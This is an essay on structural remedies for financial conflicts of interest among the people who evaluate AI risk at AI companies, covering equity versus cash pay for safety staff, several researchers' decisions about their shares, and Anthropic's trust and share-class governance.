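# Structural remedies for financial conflicts of interest in judgments about AI risk

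## What a financial conflict of interest is and what a remedy must do

Someone has a conflict of interest when a personal interest could sway a judgment they make on behalf of others, whether or not it does. The conflict is financial when the interest is money. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears in her court has a financial conflict, and so does a doctor who runs the trial of a drug he has patented.

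Companies that develop advanced AI have the same problem. Before such a company releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and its managers and directors decide whether the results are acceptable. Many of these people hold equity (shares in the company or rights to receive them), so a finding that the model is too dangerous can cost them money. Courts, drug regulators and financial auditors have dealt with similar conflicts for decades, both by urging people to be fair and declare what they own and by using structural remedies, which are rules that change who holds a stake or who decides.

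### Conflict, bias and appearance

The usual definition of a conflict of interest in medicine and research comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's health or the validity of a trial. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, typically money. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) later emphasized risk, counting circumstances as a conflict if people reasonably believe, from experience of similar cases, that the circumstances create a substantial risk of undue influence.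 For someone who tests an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate account of the danger it poses to people, and the value of her shares is a secondary interest.

Thompson regards most secondary interests as legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. He doesn't claim that money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. Rules focus on money because regulators can count it and can therefore treat people alike.

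A financial stake biases a judgment only if the same person would have judged differently without it. A tester with a fortune in shares who reports every danger she finds has a conflict of interest but no bias, so being honest doesn't rebut a charge of conflict. Harvard's Ash Center recalls Charles Wilson, the head of General Motors whom Eisenhower chose as secretary of defense, who told senators that he had long seen no difference between the country's good and his company's. He may well have meant it, but outsiders cannot check such a claim without an intrusive inquiry into motives, and Thompson adds that people do not always know their own motives. Judging the decision instead of the finances doesn't help much either, because those competent to judge it may be able to do so only after the damage. An AI company's mistaken safety clearance, for example, might come to light only through an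 accident.

Many codes of conduct separate an "actual" conflict from an "apparent" one. Thompson thinks this is a mistake, because every conflict of interest concerns how a situation looks to reasonable people who cannot know what the decision-maker is thinking. Calling a conflict merely apparent implies that nothing is wrong until the money has distorted a judgment, and by then the offence is a different one, such as misconduct or bribery. The term "apparent" also invites accusations from people who know little about the case. It is clearer to separate what a judge privately thinks (her belief), what she says (her report) and how trustworthy she looks to others (her appearance). Thompson says conflict-of-interest rules are meant to protect the judgment and to sustain public confidence in it, and a rule may do one without the other.

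The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) grades the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the stake is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person judging has more discretion. One example it gives is equity in a small biotechnology company, whose value can multiply or fall to almost nothing on the result of a single clinical trial. The potential harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks if independent reviewers check the work. A senior safety tester at an AI company rates high on most of these criteria. She has wide discretion because there are few settled methods, and outsiders may never see her evidence. A junior colleague who runs a fixed set of tests has less room for bias, just as a laboratory technician has less than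 the scientist in charge.

### Careers, friendships and convictions

In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016) begin *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* with this case and argue that such reasoning confuses having an interest with having a conflict of interest.

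They offer three rules of thumb for what counts as a conflict of interest. First, it must be possible, at least in theory, to eliminate the conflict. An investigator's shares can count because she can sell them, but her training does not because she cannot undo it. Second, a conflict pushes judgment in a predictable direction, as when industry money biases studies in favour of the sponsor's product. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when tobacco funding distorted a whole body of research on secondhand smoke. Personal relationships can qualify, since people can reorganise who supervises whom and usually favour their friends, though the effects seldom spread far. Convictions do not qualify, and neither does the wish for fame, since a scientist can become famous on either side of a dispute.

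Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of US drug advisory committees that had excluded experts for "intellectual" conflicts. Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the committees had excluded nobody for supporting a drug. This is evidence that the committees enforced the rule unevenly, but it doesn't show that strong beliefs have no effect on judgment.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, favour the wider use of the term. They argue that status and reputation strongly drive behaviour, perhaps more strongly than money, and they doubt Thompson's fixed ranking of interests. A doctor doing routine paperwork for a patient, for example, may rightly break off to comfort her own distressed child. They think two interests can conflict even if neither should always come first. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse to provide treatments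 on grounds of conscience, extends the term to moral conviction. Some official rules also define interests broadly. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, the code of NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidelines, counts publicly expressing a clear opinion on the matter under review as a "personal non-pecuniary interest".

*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications and found that 96% used the term in the wider sense, treating non-financial interests as conflicts. But the review included only publications that discussed the subject, and about two in five were editorials or commentaries, so the figure measures opinion among people who already thought the subject worth writing about.

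In choosing a remedy, whether an interest can be eliminated matters more than what it is called. An AI company can pay a tester in cash instead of shares, but it cannot remove her belief that AI will cure diseases. The rule about direction seems less reliable inside a company than in a university, because an employee who depends on her managers for promotion has a career interest that favors the same judgments as her shares. A researcher known for public warnings may have an opposing interest in protecting her reputation, and under a code like NICE's she would have to declare her opinion. If a company then excluded people for stated opinions, it could lose those most willing to report a danger, which is roughly what happened on the drug committees.

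### What a warning costs a shareholder

Equity promised to an employee usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a later date or schedule, and someone who leaves earlier forfeits whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that he gave up his equity to leave. He left after four months, and stock vested only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. A warning that frightened investors away from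 the whole industry would lower the value of that stock, while one that damaged only Anthropic might raise it.

The price of a share depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. A credible warning lowers those expectations because the company may have to delay a release or pay for new safeguards, customers may leave, and regulators may step in. If the shares do not trade on an exchange, the fall appears in the price investors offer at the next funding round.

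An employee with $5 million in shares might find a dangerous ability in a model that is about to go on sale. If her warning cut the share price by 30%, she would lose $1.5 million, or three years' pay on a salary of $500,000. Thompson recommends measuring a stake chiefly against typical income in the profession.

Silence can cost her money too. Suppose that, without her warning, an accident that makes the shares worthless has probability *q*, and that the warning would prevent it. If she stays silent, her shares are worth 5 × (1 − *q*) million dollars on average. If she speaks, they are worth $3.5 million. Speaking leaves her richer only if *q* is above 30%, which is the expected percentage fall in the share price, however many shares she owns. The people an accident would injure would want to hear about a much smaller risk. Her shares cannot fall below zero, so once an accident is bad enough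 to ruin the company, she loses no more money if it harms more people. If she can sell before the accident, even a risk above 30% may give her no financial reason to speak. This calculation leaves out her own safety, which may matter more to her than the shares.

### Three routes from money to judgment

The employee may knowingly soften her report, writing that the results are inconclusive even though she believes the model is dangerous. The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes Coxon's claim that AI executives and senior researchers do something similar, choosing careful phrases for the press and expressing fear in private. This is one man's account, and the motive he gave, a wish to sound sensible, may have nothing to do with share prices.

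She may also come to believe what suits her. A casebook from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) notes that researchers can put other interests ahead of their duties "knowingly or unknowingly". Psychologists call the unknowing version motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. A person who wants a particular answer uses the methods of reasoning most likely to produce it, instead of those she would think most appropriate if she wanted only to be accurate. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support the answer and builds a case that would persuade a neutral observer, without realising that she has drawn on only part of what she knows. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". Because the case has to look reasonable,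 her wishes can move her belief only as far as the evidence allows.

How much room a tester has to reason her way to the conclusion she wants depends on the test. If a model has written out working instructions for a nerve agent, she can hardly explain the finding away. But if it has completed a dangerous task in two attempts out of ten, she can attribute the successes to luck, recall flaws in the test and doubt that a criminal would persist. Much of the evidence about AI risk seems similarly arguable, so Kunda's mechanism is a serious worry here, although she based it on psychological research, not on studies of people with millions of dollars in shares.

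The remaining route is selection, which doesn't require anyone to be biased. Equity appeals more to people who expect the company to flourish than to people who expect a disaster or a government ban. If half of 100 qualified candidates put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other half put it at 20%, their average is 11%. If 45 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists take the job, the average among the staff is about 5%, even though they all report their honest opinions. Departures of worried employees have the same effect, whether or not they profited from their stock. NDTV notes that most researchers who left AI companies over safety fears had stayed for years and cashed out their stock first. Coxon left early and without his shares.

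A change in pay affects these routes unequally. Once the company pays the tester in cash and she holds no shares, she no longer has $1.5 million to gain by shading her report, though she may still fear for her job, and her manager may still own shares. Cash pay also removes one source of motivated reasoning, but it cannot undo a conclusion she has already reached or remove her loyalty to colleagues. Timing probably matters. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. New pay terms mostly cannot fix selection, because they do not change who already works at the company. They may change who applies later, but a person who thinks the company should not exist will turn down a job there even if it pays in cash.

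### The remedies and the five premises behind them

Some remedies remove the financial stake. A company can create an equity-free role, whose holder receives no shares in the company she judges, or an official can divest, which means selling or irrevocably giving up a holding. A founder's pledge to give shares away later removes the stake only if it binds him, because otherwise he can change his mind and keep them. Other remedies remove the person from the decision. In a recusal, a director keeps her shares and her seat but takes no part in deciding one question. A third kind of remedy gives the decision to someone else, such as an outside panel or auditor. Recusal differs from this because the rest of the board still decides the question, and they may own shares too.

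Thompson sorts the tools differently, into disclosure, management and prohibition. He counts divestiture, blind trusts and independent oversight as management, and warns that management amounts to permission unless someone independent keeps monitoring the conflict.

Disclosure does not remove the financial stake. Even if the tester states on the first page of her report that she owns $5 million in shares, a warning would still cost her $1.5 million. Her readers may be unable to work out how far to discount her findings and may have no other tester to turn to. Thompson adds that disclosure can make people more trusting when they ought to be wary, and Bero and Grundy fear that people who have disclosed will feel licensed to do nothing more. Later experiments have examined these effects. Structural remedies still depend on disclosure, because a company cannot order an employee to sell shares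 that it doesn't know about.

The argument that a structural remedy will lead to safer decisions has five premises:

1. The stake biases the judgment.
2. The remedy removes the stake, or at least keeps it out of the decision.
3. The bias goes when the stake goes.
4. The judge who remains knows enough.
5. The people in charge act on the judgment.

The argument depends on all five premises. The first may be false where the evidence is too clear to distort. The second is false if a tester gives up her shares but keeps a bonus tied to the company's valuation, and the third is false if she formed her views during years as a shareholder.

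The difficulty with the fourth is expertise. Bauer and colleagues report a recurring observation in their literature that the people with the fewest ties to a field also tend to know the least about it. The National Academies accept that a hospital may sometimes let the scientist who holds the patent on a treatment help design an early trial, because nobody else can make sure that doctors use the treatment safely. Official permission to take part despite a conflict is called a waiver. Strict rules can exclude useful people for little gain. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* describes an education economist whom US rules barred from work on federal student loans because she, like tens of millions of Americans, was still repaying one.

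The fifth premise concerns who has the power to release a model. A tester who owns no shares may report a danger to executives who own many, and the executives may release the model anyway.

A remedy can raise public confidence even if some of these premises are false. People who cannot examine the evidence may trust a tester more once they learn that she owns no shares, even if her shares had never influenced her. If her judgment was already sound, that added trust is a gain, and Thompson counts it among the purposes of such rules. But if the third, fourth or fifth premise is false, the public trusts the decision more even though it is no safer than before.

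## Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares

An equity-free role at an AI company pays only cash, in amounts that do not depend on the company's value. The employee gets no shares, no stock options and no bonus linked to the share price. A company can create such a role by replacing the equity in an ordinary pay package with cash. For example, instead of offering a safety tester a salary of $300,000 and $600,000 a year in shares, it could offer her a salary of $900,000.

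Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares is different from paying them less. A tester who turns down her shares and gets nothing in return also has no stake in the company, but she gives up two thirds of her income, which few people will do. Shares that vest later are no substitute for cash, because they prolong the conflict. Until they vest, the tester has reason to hope for a high share price and has to keep her managers happy enough that they don't dismiss her.

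"Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI proves safe and greatly improves the world. Its effect depends on whose success triggers the payment. Suppose a tester will receive $5 million if her own company builds such an AI. The chance of this is 70% if the company releases its next model now, but 50% if she delays it by speaking up, since a rival may get there first. She expects $3.5 million from a release and $2.5 million from a delay, so she still has a reason to stay silent. Now suppose the payment depends on AI going well for the world, whoever builds it, and the delay raises the chance of that from 70% to 80%. She then expects $4 million from the delay, and her interest matches the public's. Under this version, however, someone would have to rule, perhaps decades later, on whether AI had gone well.

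Paying safety staff in cash removes a reason to understate danger, but it doesn't encourage them to look hard for it. A company could encourage this by paying evaluators nothing until events proved a warning right and then awarding a huge prize, but only people with other income could afford to take that job. Anyone else might have to accept money from someone with their own aims. Also, if a warning leads the company to withdraw a model, events may never show whether the warning was right.

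### The argument for cash

The proposal comes from *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short September 2024 post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. Its author suspects that making AI systems reliably do what people intend is hard. But even if it is easy, the author argues, survival may require companies to get some basic things right, including pay, which they currently get wrong.

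Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity. The argument for paying safety staff in cash depends partly on the premise that this equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. That seems right for a company whose share price depends on models it has yet to build, but postponing a single release might cost shareholders little.

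The people whose job is to sound the alarm could therefore lose large sums by doing so. This alone doesn't show that they judge badly, and the post leaves that step unstated. The best support for it is that evidence about AI risk is seldom clear enough to rule out motivated reasoning. It will also rarely be obvious that one person's objection would prevent a catastrophe.

An employee who holds shares might answer that she never thinks about them when she argues for a costly precaution, and that her friends, her colleagues and the city she lives in shape her views far more. Her not thinking about the shares is weak evidence that they don't influence her, because she probably wouldn't notice if they did. She may well be right that the other influences are stronger, which is a reason to expect only a modest gain from cash pay, but the company can change how it pays her more easily than it can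 change her friends.

The post concludes that companies could avoid the conflict "simply by compensating risk evaluators in cash instead". Most objections are about whether avoiding the conflict is that simple.

### Whether a warning should cost its author money

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes what he considers the strongest objection to paying safety staff in cash, though he does not endorse it. If evaluators own as many shares as everyone else, they stand to lose a lot of money by giving a warning that could shut the company down, so listeners can infer that they mean it. Economists call this a costly signal, and a warning is easier to dismiss when the person giving it has nothing to lose.

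The objection is sound but incomplete, because the money that evaluators with shares could lose by objecting makes their warnings more convincing but also rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators with shares object to 60 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, to 18 of the safe ones. About 77% of their warnings are correct, so executives have good reason to listen, but the evaluators miss 40 dangerous models. Evaluators on cash pay object to 90 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. Only half of their warnings are correct, but they miss just 10 dangerous models. Which group is better depends on whether executives would act on a warning that has an even chance of being right, and on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay.

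Evaluators who didn't care about money would not miss dangers because they owned shares, and Greenblatt thinks the case for paying such people in equity would be fairly good. But colleagues who knew they didn't care about money would see the evaluators' warnings as less of a sacrifice.

One reply is that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, have its evaluators estimate the risk, and act on the estimate. If its response depends on how much a warning cost the evaluator who gave it, its procedure for managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agrees that this would be ideal, but he doesn't expect AI companies to achieve it, and he thinks good rules are hard to write in advance. Given what he knows of the companies today, he still favours paying evaluators in cash.

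An evaluator who owns shares may persuade her colleagues to accept a delay by telling them it will lower the value of her shares as much as theirs. The public has more trouble working out where a company's interest lies. Many people think AI companies talk about human extinction because it is good for business, so a shareholder's warning can look like advertising to them.

A related objection is that colleagues may respect a costly decision from evaluators who share their pay and prospects, but resent the same decision from outsiders, which is how separate pay might make evaluators seem. This is plausible, but an evaluator who feels part of the team will also find it harder to make a decision that costs the team money. Whatever form their pay takes, a company can keep some of the goodwill by seating evaluators among the engineers and involving them early.

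### Cost, job titles and the risk of dismissal

Young companies pay in equity partly because they are short of cash. On the figures above, replacing shares with cash would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but $30 million for 50 evaluators. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The $30 million is less than 0.05% of that, so a lack of money can hardly be what stops a company of this size from paying its evaluators in cash.

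A rising share price creates a more awkward problem. If the shares double before they vest, an engineer who accepted $600,000 of them has $1.2 million, while an evaluator who took cash has $600,000. The company could raise her salary to match, but once she expects such raises, her income depends on the share price again. The company therefore has to fix her pay in advance and accept that in good years she will earn less than colleagues with shares. Some evaluators will ask to move to jobs that come with shares.

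It is also hard to say who counts as an evaluator. The people who try to make a model misbehave before release clearly do, but the researcher who designs the tests and the manager who summarises the results may influence the verdict just as much. Executives usually have the most influence and the most shares. Under a narrow definition, employees with shares would still interpret the findings. A broad definition could include every technical and policy employee, at a cost closer to the $600 million. Someone who moved between product work and evaluation would have to change her form of pay each time, which would discourage such moves. Still, a company needs to know who is responsible for judging risk anyway, and having to list them for the payroll might be useful.

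The most serious limit of paying in cash is that an evaluator can still lose her salary. An evaluator who earns $900,000 in cash and could earn $400,000 elsewhere loses $500,000 a year if her managers dismiss her for making trouble. The proposal is much stronger with a fixed-term contract or severance pay that the company owes her however she leaves, because either would reduce her fear of dismissal.

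Cash pay does more to reduce conflicts of interest among new employees than among existing ones. Someone who joins on these terms will have no stake after five years, when a colleague paid in shares might have $5 million worth. An evaluator who already owns $5 million in shares still owns them after the company switches her pay to cash, and she may be unable to sell them at once even if she wants to. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

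### What the companies do now

As of November 2026, no frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) is publicly known to pay its safety staff without equity. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argued that the proposal is a useful test because it looks easy to carry out, so a company that doesn't adopt it reveals something about its incentives. This is partly right, since the price of $30 million suggests that companies do not see the conflict as urgent. But evaluators may prefer shares in a company whose value is climbing, and a company that offered only cash might lose them to a rival.

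Anthropic instead reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that the money on offer makes it harder to keep employees who believe in the company's mission. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy.

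The question might screen out people who care mostly about money. But anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer, and Fore reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching. Even a sincere answer describes how someone feels before owning any shares, and people who pass the interview still end up with a financial stake.

### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted the shares

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, for a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its AI model, Claude. He discussed the conflict of interest in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and in a reply to a reader who asked why he felt comfortable taking equity.

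Carlsmith concedes most of the case against him. He agrees that employees who influence the balance between safety and commercial success will lose money if they choose safety, and a lot if the company drops out of the race. He thinks equity can bias an employee's view of the evidence and, even if she sees the evidence clearly, give her a reason to prefer what is good for shareholders to what is good for the world. He thinks refusing the shares would go far towards removing both problems and would let outsiders see that he had removed them, though at present he cares more about the bias itself than about how it looks. He adds that a salary can also bias people.

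He accepted the equity anyway, partly because of what he could donate. He guesses that many people who share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, should be glad on balance that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and some safety staff, did not refuse their shares. He says this depends on how much they eventually give and to what. Anthropic also adds to some employees' donations. His private reasons include security, freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, help for his family and perhaps the cost of raising children. He plans to take the shares for now, arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, and give them up later if he changes his mind.

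Carlsmith then separates four policies that people tend to run together:

- No employee of a frontier AI company holds equity, and everyone is paid in cash.
- Only safety staff are paid in cash, and their total pay stays comparable to that of other staff.
- Safety staff are paid substantially less than other staff.
- The companies change nothing, but safety staff come under informal pressure to refuse their equity and so take a very large pay cut.

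He is unsure which of these would be best to promote. He worries that lower pay would lead strong researchers who care somewhat about safety and also about money to work on making models more capable instead. The same worry applies to informal pressure, and it seems justified in both cases.

Most of Carlsmith's reasons for taking the shares are objections to giving them up for nothing in return. They have much less force against the second policy, equal pay in cash, which *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* recommends. An employee can donate cash, save it or spend it on her children as easily as shares. She would lose only the chance that the shares rise, along with any tax advantage or matching gift that comes with donating them. Still, his choice suggests that companies cannot expect thoughtful and worried employees to solve the problem one by one.

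His job also shows the problem with basing a rule on job titles. A narrow rule for evaluators would probably miss him because he doesn't run tests before a release, even though he helps decide how the model should behave.

### Two researchers who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI withdrew them, and he kept his equity.

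The case shows that a company can use shares to discourage criticism even after an employee has earned them and left. The pressure affected what people said and didn't require them to change what they believed. An employee paid in cash would have had no shares to forfeit, though a company could attach a similar condition to severance pay. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that a large stake doesn't silence everyone, but it can't show how many people are silenced, since those who signed and kept quiet attracted no attention.

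Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before the first of his shares there would have vested. He did not yet own the shares he gave up, but he could have waited for the first of them, so his departure is some evidence that he meant what he said. It is not evidence that equity had distorted Anthropic's safety judgments. Coxon, who had worked on training models, told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

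His audience cared more about his OpenAI shares. At Stanford University that November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed he could take the moral high ground by giving them up, called them "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He had not disclosed how much he held. People ridiculed him on social media. Within days, according to The Standard, he pledged to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

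On the costly-signal view, his OpenAI stake should have made him more credible, because he was speaking against his own financial interest when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Reich and the online critics instead treated the shares as a reason to doubt him. This is a single episode, and much of the scorn may have been for his tone. But it fits the suspicion that the public gives little credit for a sacrifice it cannot measure, and that an outside critic is better off owning no shares.

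### An evaluator surrounded by shareholders

Suppose a company pays an evaluator entirely in cash, but her manager, her husband and her closest colleagues all work there and hold shares. The week before a model is due for release, she finds debatable evidence that it can sometimes help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.

Paying a safety employee in cash does not remove her financial conflict if her husband owns shares in the company. If he holds $5 million in shares and her warning would cut the price by 30%, their household loses $1.5 million, the same as if she held the shares herself. An equity-free role therefore has to cover a spouse's holdings, or the company has to give the case to someone else. Covering them is harder than changing her salary, because her husband has his own job and property, and the company cannot simply order him to sell.

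Selling the shares might not be enough in any case. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) responded to Adam Scholl, who had asked whether he was doing anything about the money his family stood to lose if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky said that his wife, the president of Anthropic, had no plan to divest fully, that the decision was hers, and that her shares carried important voting rights. He also thought divesting would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, "equity or no". Karnofsky was joining a think tank, and his point applies with more force to someone who tests a company's models. An evaluator whose husband's career and reputation depend on the company has a reason to want it to succeed even after he has sold every share.

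A safety employee paid in cash may still face a milder conflict of interest, because a warning that lowers the share price would hurt her friends at the company financially, and she may not want that. If they plan to give much of their wealth to charities she supports, the warning would also reduce those donations, and she may care about that more than about her own salary. A company can do little about either concern short of paying everyone in cash.

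A safety employee's manager can entirely undo the benefit of paying her in cash. If she reports that the model is dangerous, he can ask for another round of tests, describe her finding as preliminary in his summary, or recommend a release with a minor safeguard, and he may sincerely believe that each step is reasonable. Her report is more trustworthy than it would have been if she owned shares, but the executives may never read it in her words. Paying her in cash would be more effective if she could send her report directly to people who can stop the release and hold no shares themselves.

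## Boards and trustees who hold no shares

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive and can overrule that person's decisions, so it is the natural body to act on a safety tester's warning. But shareholders normally elect the directors and can remove them, and many companies pay directors partly in shares. A director who stops a profitable release may therefore lose money and a board seat. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to change this by giving power over their boards to people who are supposed to put the public first.

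Companies often describe board members and trustees who hold no shares as independent. The word can mean that a person holds no shares, that she has no other tie to the company (such as a job or a supply contract), or that shareholders cannot take away her power. A person can meet some of these conditions and not others. A professor who owns no shares may run a laboratory that depends on the company's grants. A retired judge with no shares and no grants may lose her seat at the next shareholders' meeting. Other shareholders cannot outvote a founder who controls most of the votes, but he may own billions of dollars of stock. Stock exchanges use the word more narrowly, to mean roughly a director who doesn't work for the company or do much business with it. Such a director may own any number of shares.

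The second premise of the argument for structural remedies is that the remedy keeps the financial stake out of the decision. Board members and trustees help meet it by holding no shares and having no other ties. Whether shareholders can take away their power matters for the fifth premise, that the people in charge act on the judgment.

### How Anthropic's trustees choose its directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic concedes in its own account of its governance that this legal form is not enough. The form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

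The Trust can have up to five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair gets $25,000 more. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or on anything the company does, and they may not buy or hold its shares.

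The Trust itself owns one special share, called Class T, which carries no right to the company's profits or value. The share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Those directors vote with the rest of the board on all its decisions, including who runs the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to elect directors who were willing to do it. Similarly, if the board wanted to release a dangerous model next week, the trustees could only try to persuade or replace the directors, and a week might not be long enough for either.

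Financially, the trustees' position is close to what advocates of equity-free roles want. They get a large cash fee, and they don't need to please Anthropic's managers to keep it, because their fellow trustees decide who serves another term. However, all five of the first trustees led or had founded nonprofit organisations, and the head of a charity might hope for donations from employees who grow rich on Anthropic's shares. That is a weaker interest than owning the shares, and there is no public sign that it has influenced anyone.

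It is less clear whether the trustees know enough about AI risk. Two of the first five had worked closely on it: Paul Christiano, who founded a research group that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. Both have left. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, only three trustees remained by mid-2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thinks they represent foreign policy and economics well but the danger of losing control of AI less well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can presumably buy advice, though. Anthropic gave the Trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, and the fees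 of five trustees would have taken only about $1.5 million of that.

### The directors do receive shares

The ban on shares applies only to the trustees. In September 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy of paying each non-employee director $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 a year in stock, with the stock awards starting in 2027. The policy makes no exception for directors the Trust elects.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026. Financial Express reports that he holds 176,050 Anthropic shares. A company that he and his wife own acquired nearly all of them through an investment of about $10 million, and the rest are stock units. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range that Anthropic first gave investors, the holding is worth about $13 million. If a warning about AI risk cut the share price by 30%, the holding would lose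 about $3.9 million in value.

Narasimhan also sits on the board's new safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the only other member. So one of the two directors with special responsibility for safety has a larger stake than the tester in earlier examples, who held $5 million in shares. But Narasimhan heads a large drug company, so he may care less about $3.9 million than a tester would about $1.5 million. He also has long experience with regulators who can keep a product off the market.

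Anthropic's account of the Trust lists stock pay as one way ordinary companies make directors favour shareholders, because it "helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". Anthropic now also uses stock to pay the directors who are supposed to balance those interests against everyone else's.

The best defence of the policy is that the trustees can remove a director who puts the share price first. A director who wants to stay has to satisfy people with no financial stake, and this may well matter more to her than a few hundred thousand dollars of stock. But motivated reasoning is hard to spot from outside, especially for trustees with little technical knowledge.

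Paying cash instead of stock to the directors in the four seats that the Trust fills would cost Anthropic only $1.3 million a year. Those directors could still hold shares they bought with their own money. To prevent that, the company would have to extend the trustees' ban on holding shares to the directors they elect, and some candidates would probably decline the seat.

### Who can outvote or overrule the Trust

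Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The filing describes five classes of stock, three of which exist only to distribute votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
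| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors in a majority of the seats | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their new Class F share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If they cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and the Trust keeps its powers after that. Each founder also owns around 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $18 billion at $74 each. The founders therefore have the most money at stake, and their votes are the hardest for outsiders to defeat.

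The founders may even need to keep large holdings of Anthropic stock to retain this control. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported, while the plan was still a proposal, that the control would last only as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares, which could complicate their promises to give away most of their wealth.

On paper, the Trust's board majority protects it from the founders' votes, but in practice that majority has been incomplete. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted the seats in early October 2026, before the share sale. The Trust had four of seven, but one was vacant, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so his side would have won if the two groups had disagreed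 about a release. The vacant seat had been unfilled since Jay Kreps stepped down in May, and the trustees had the power to fill it.

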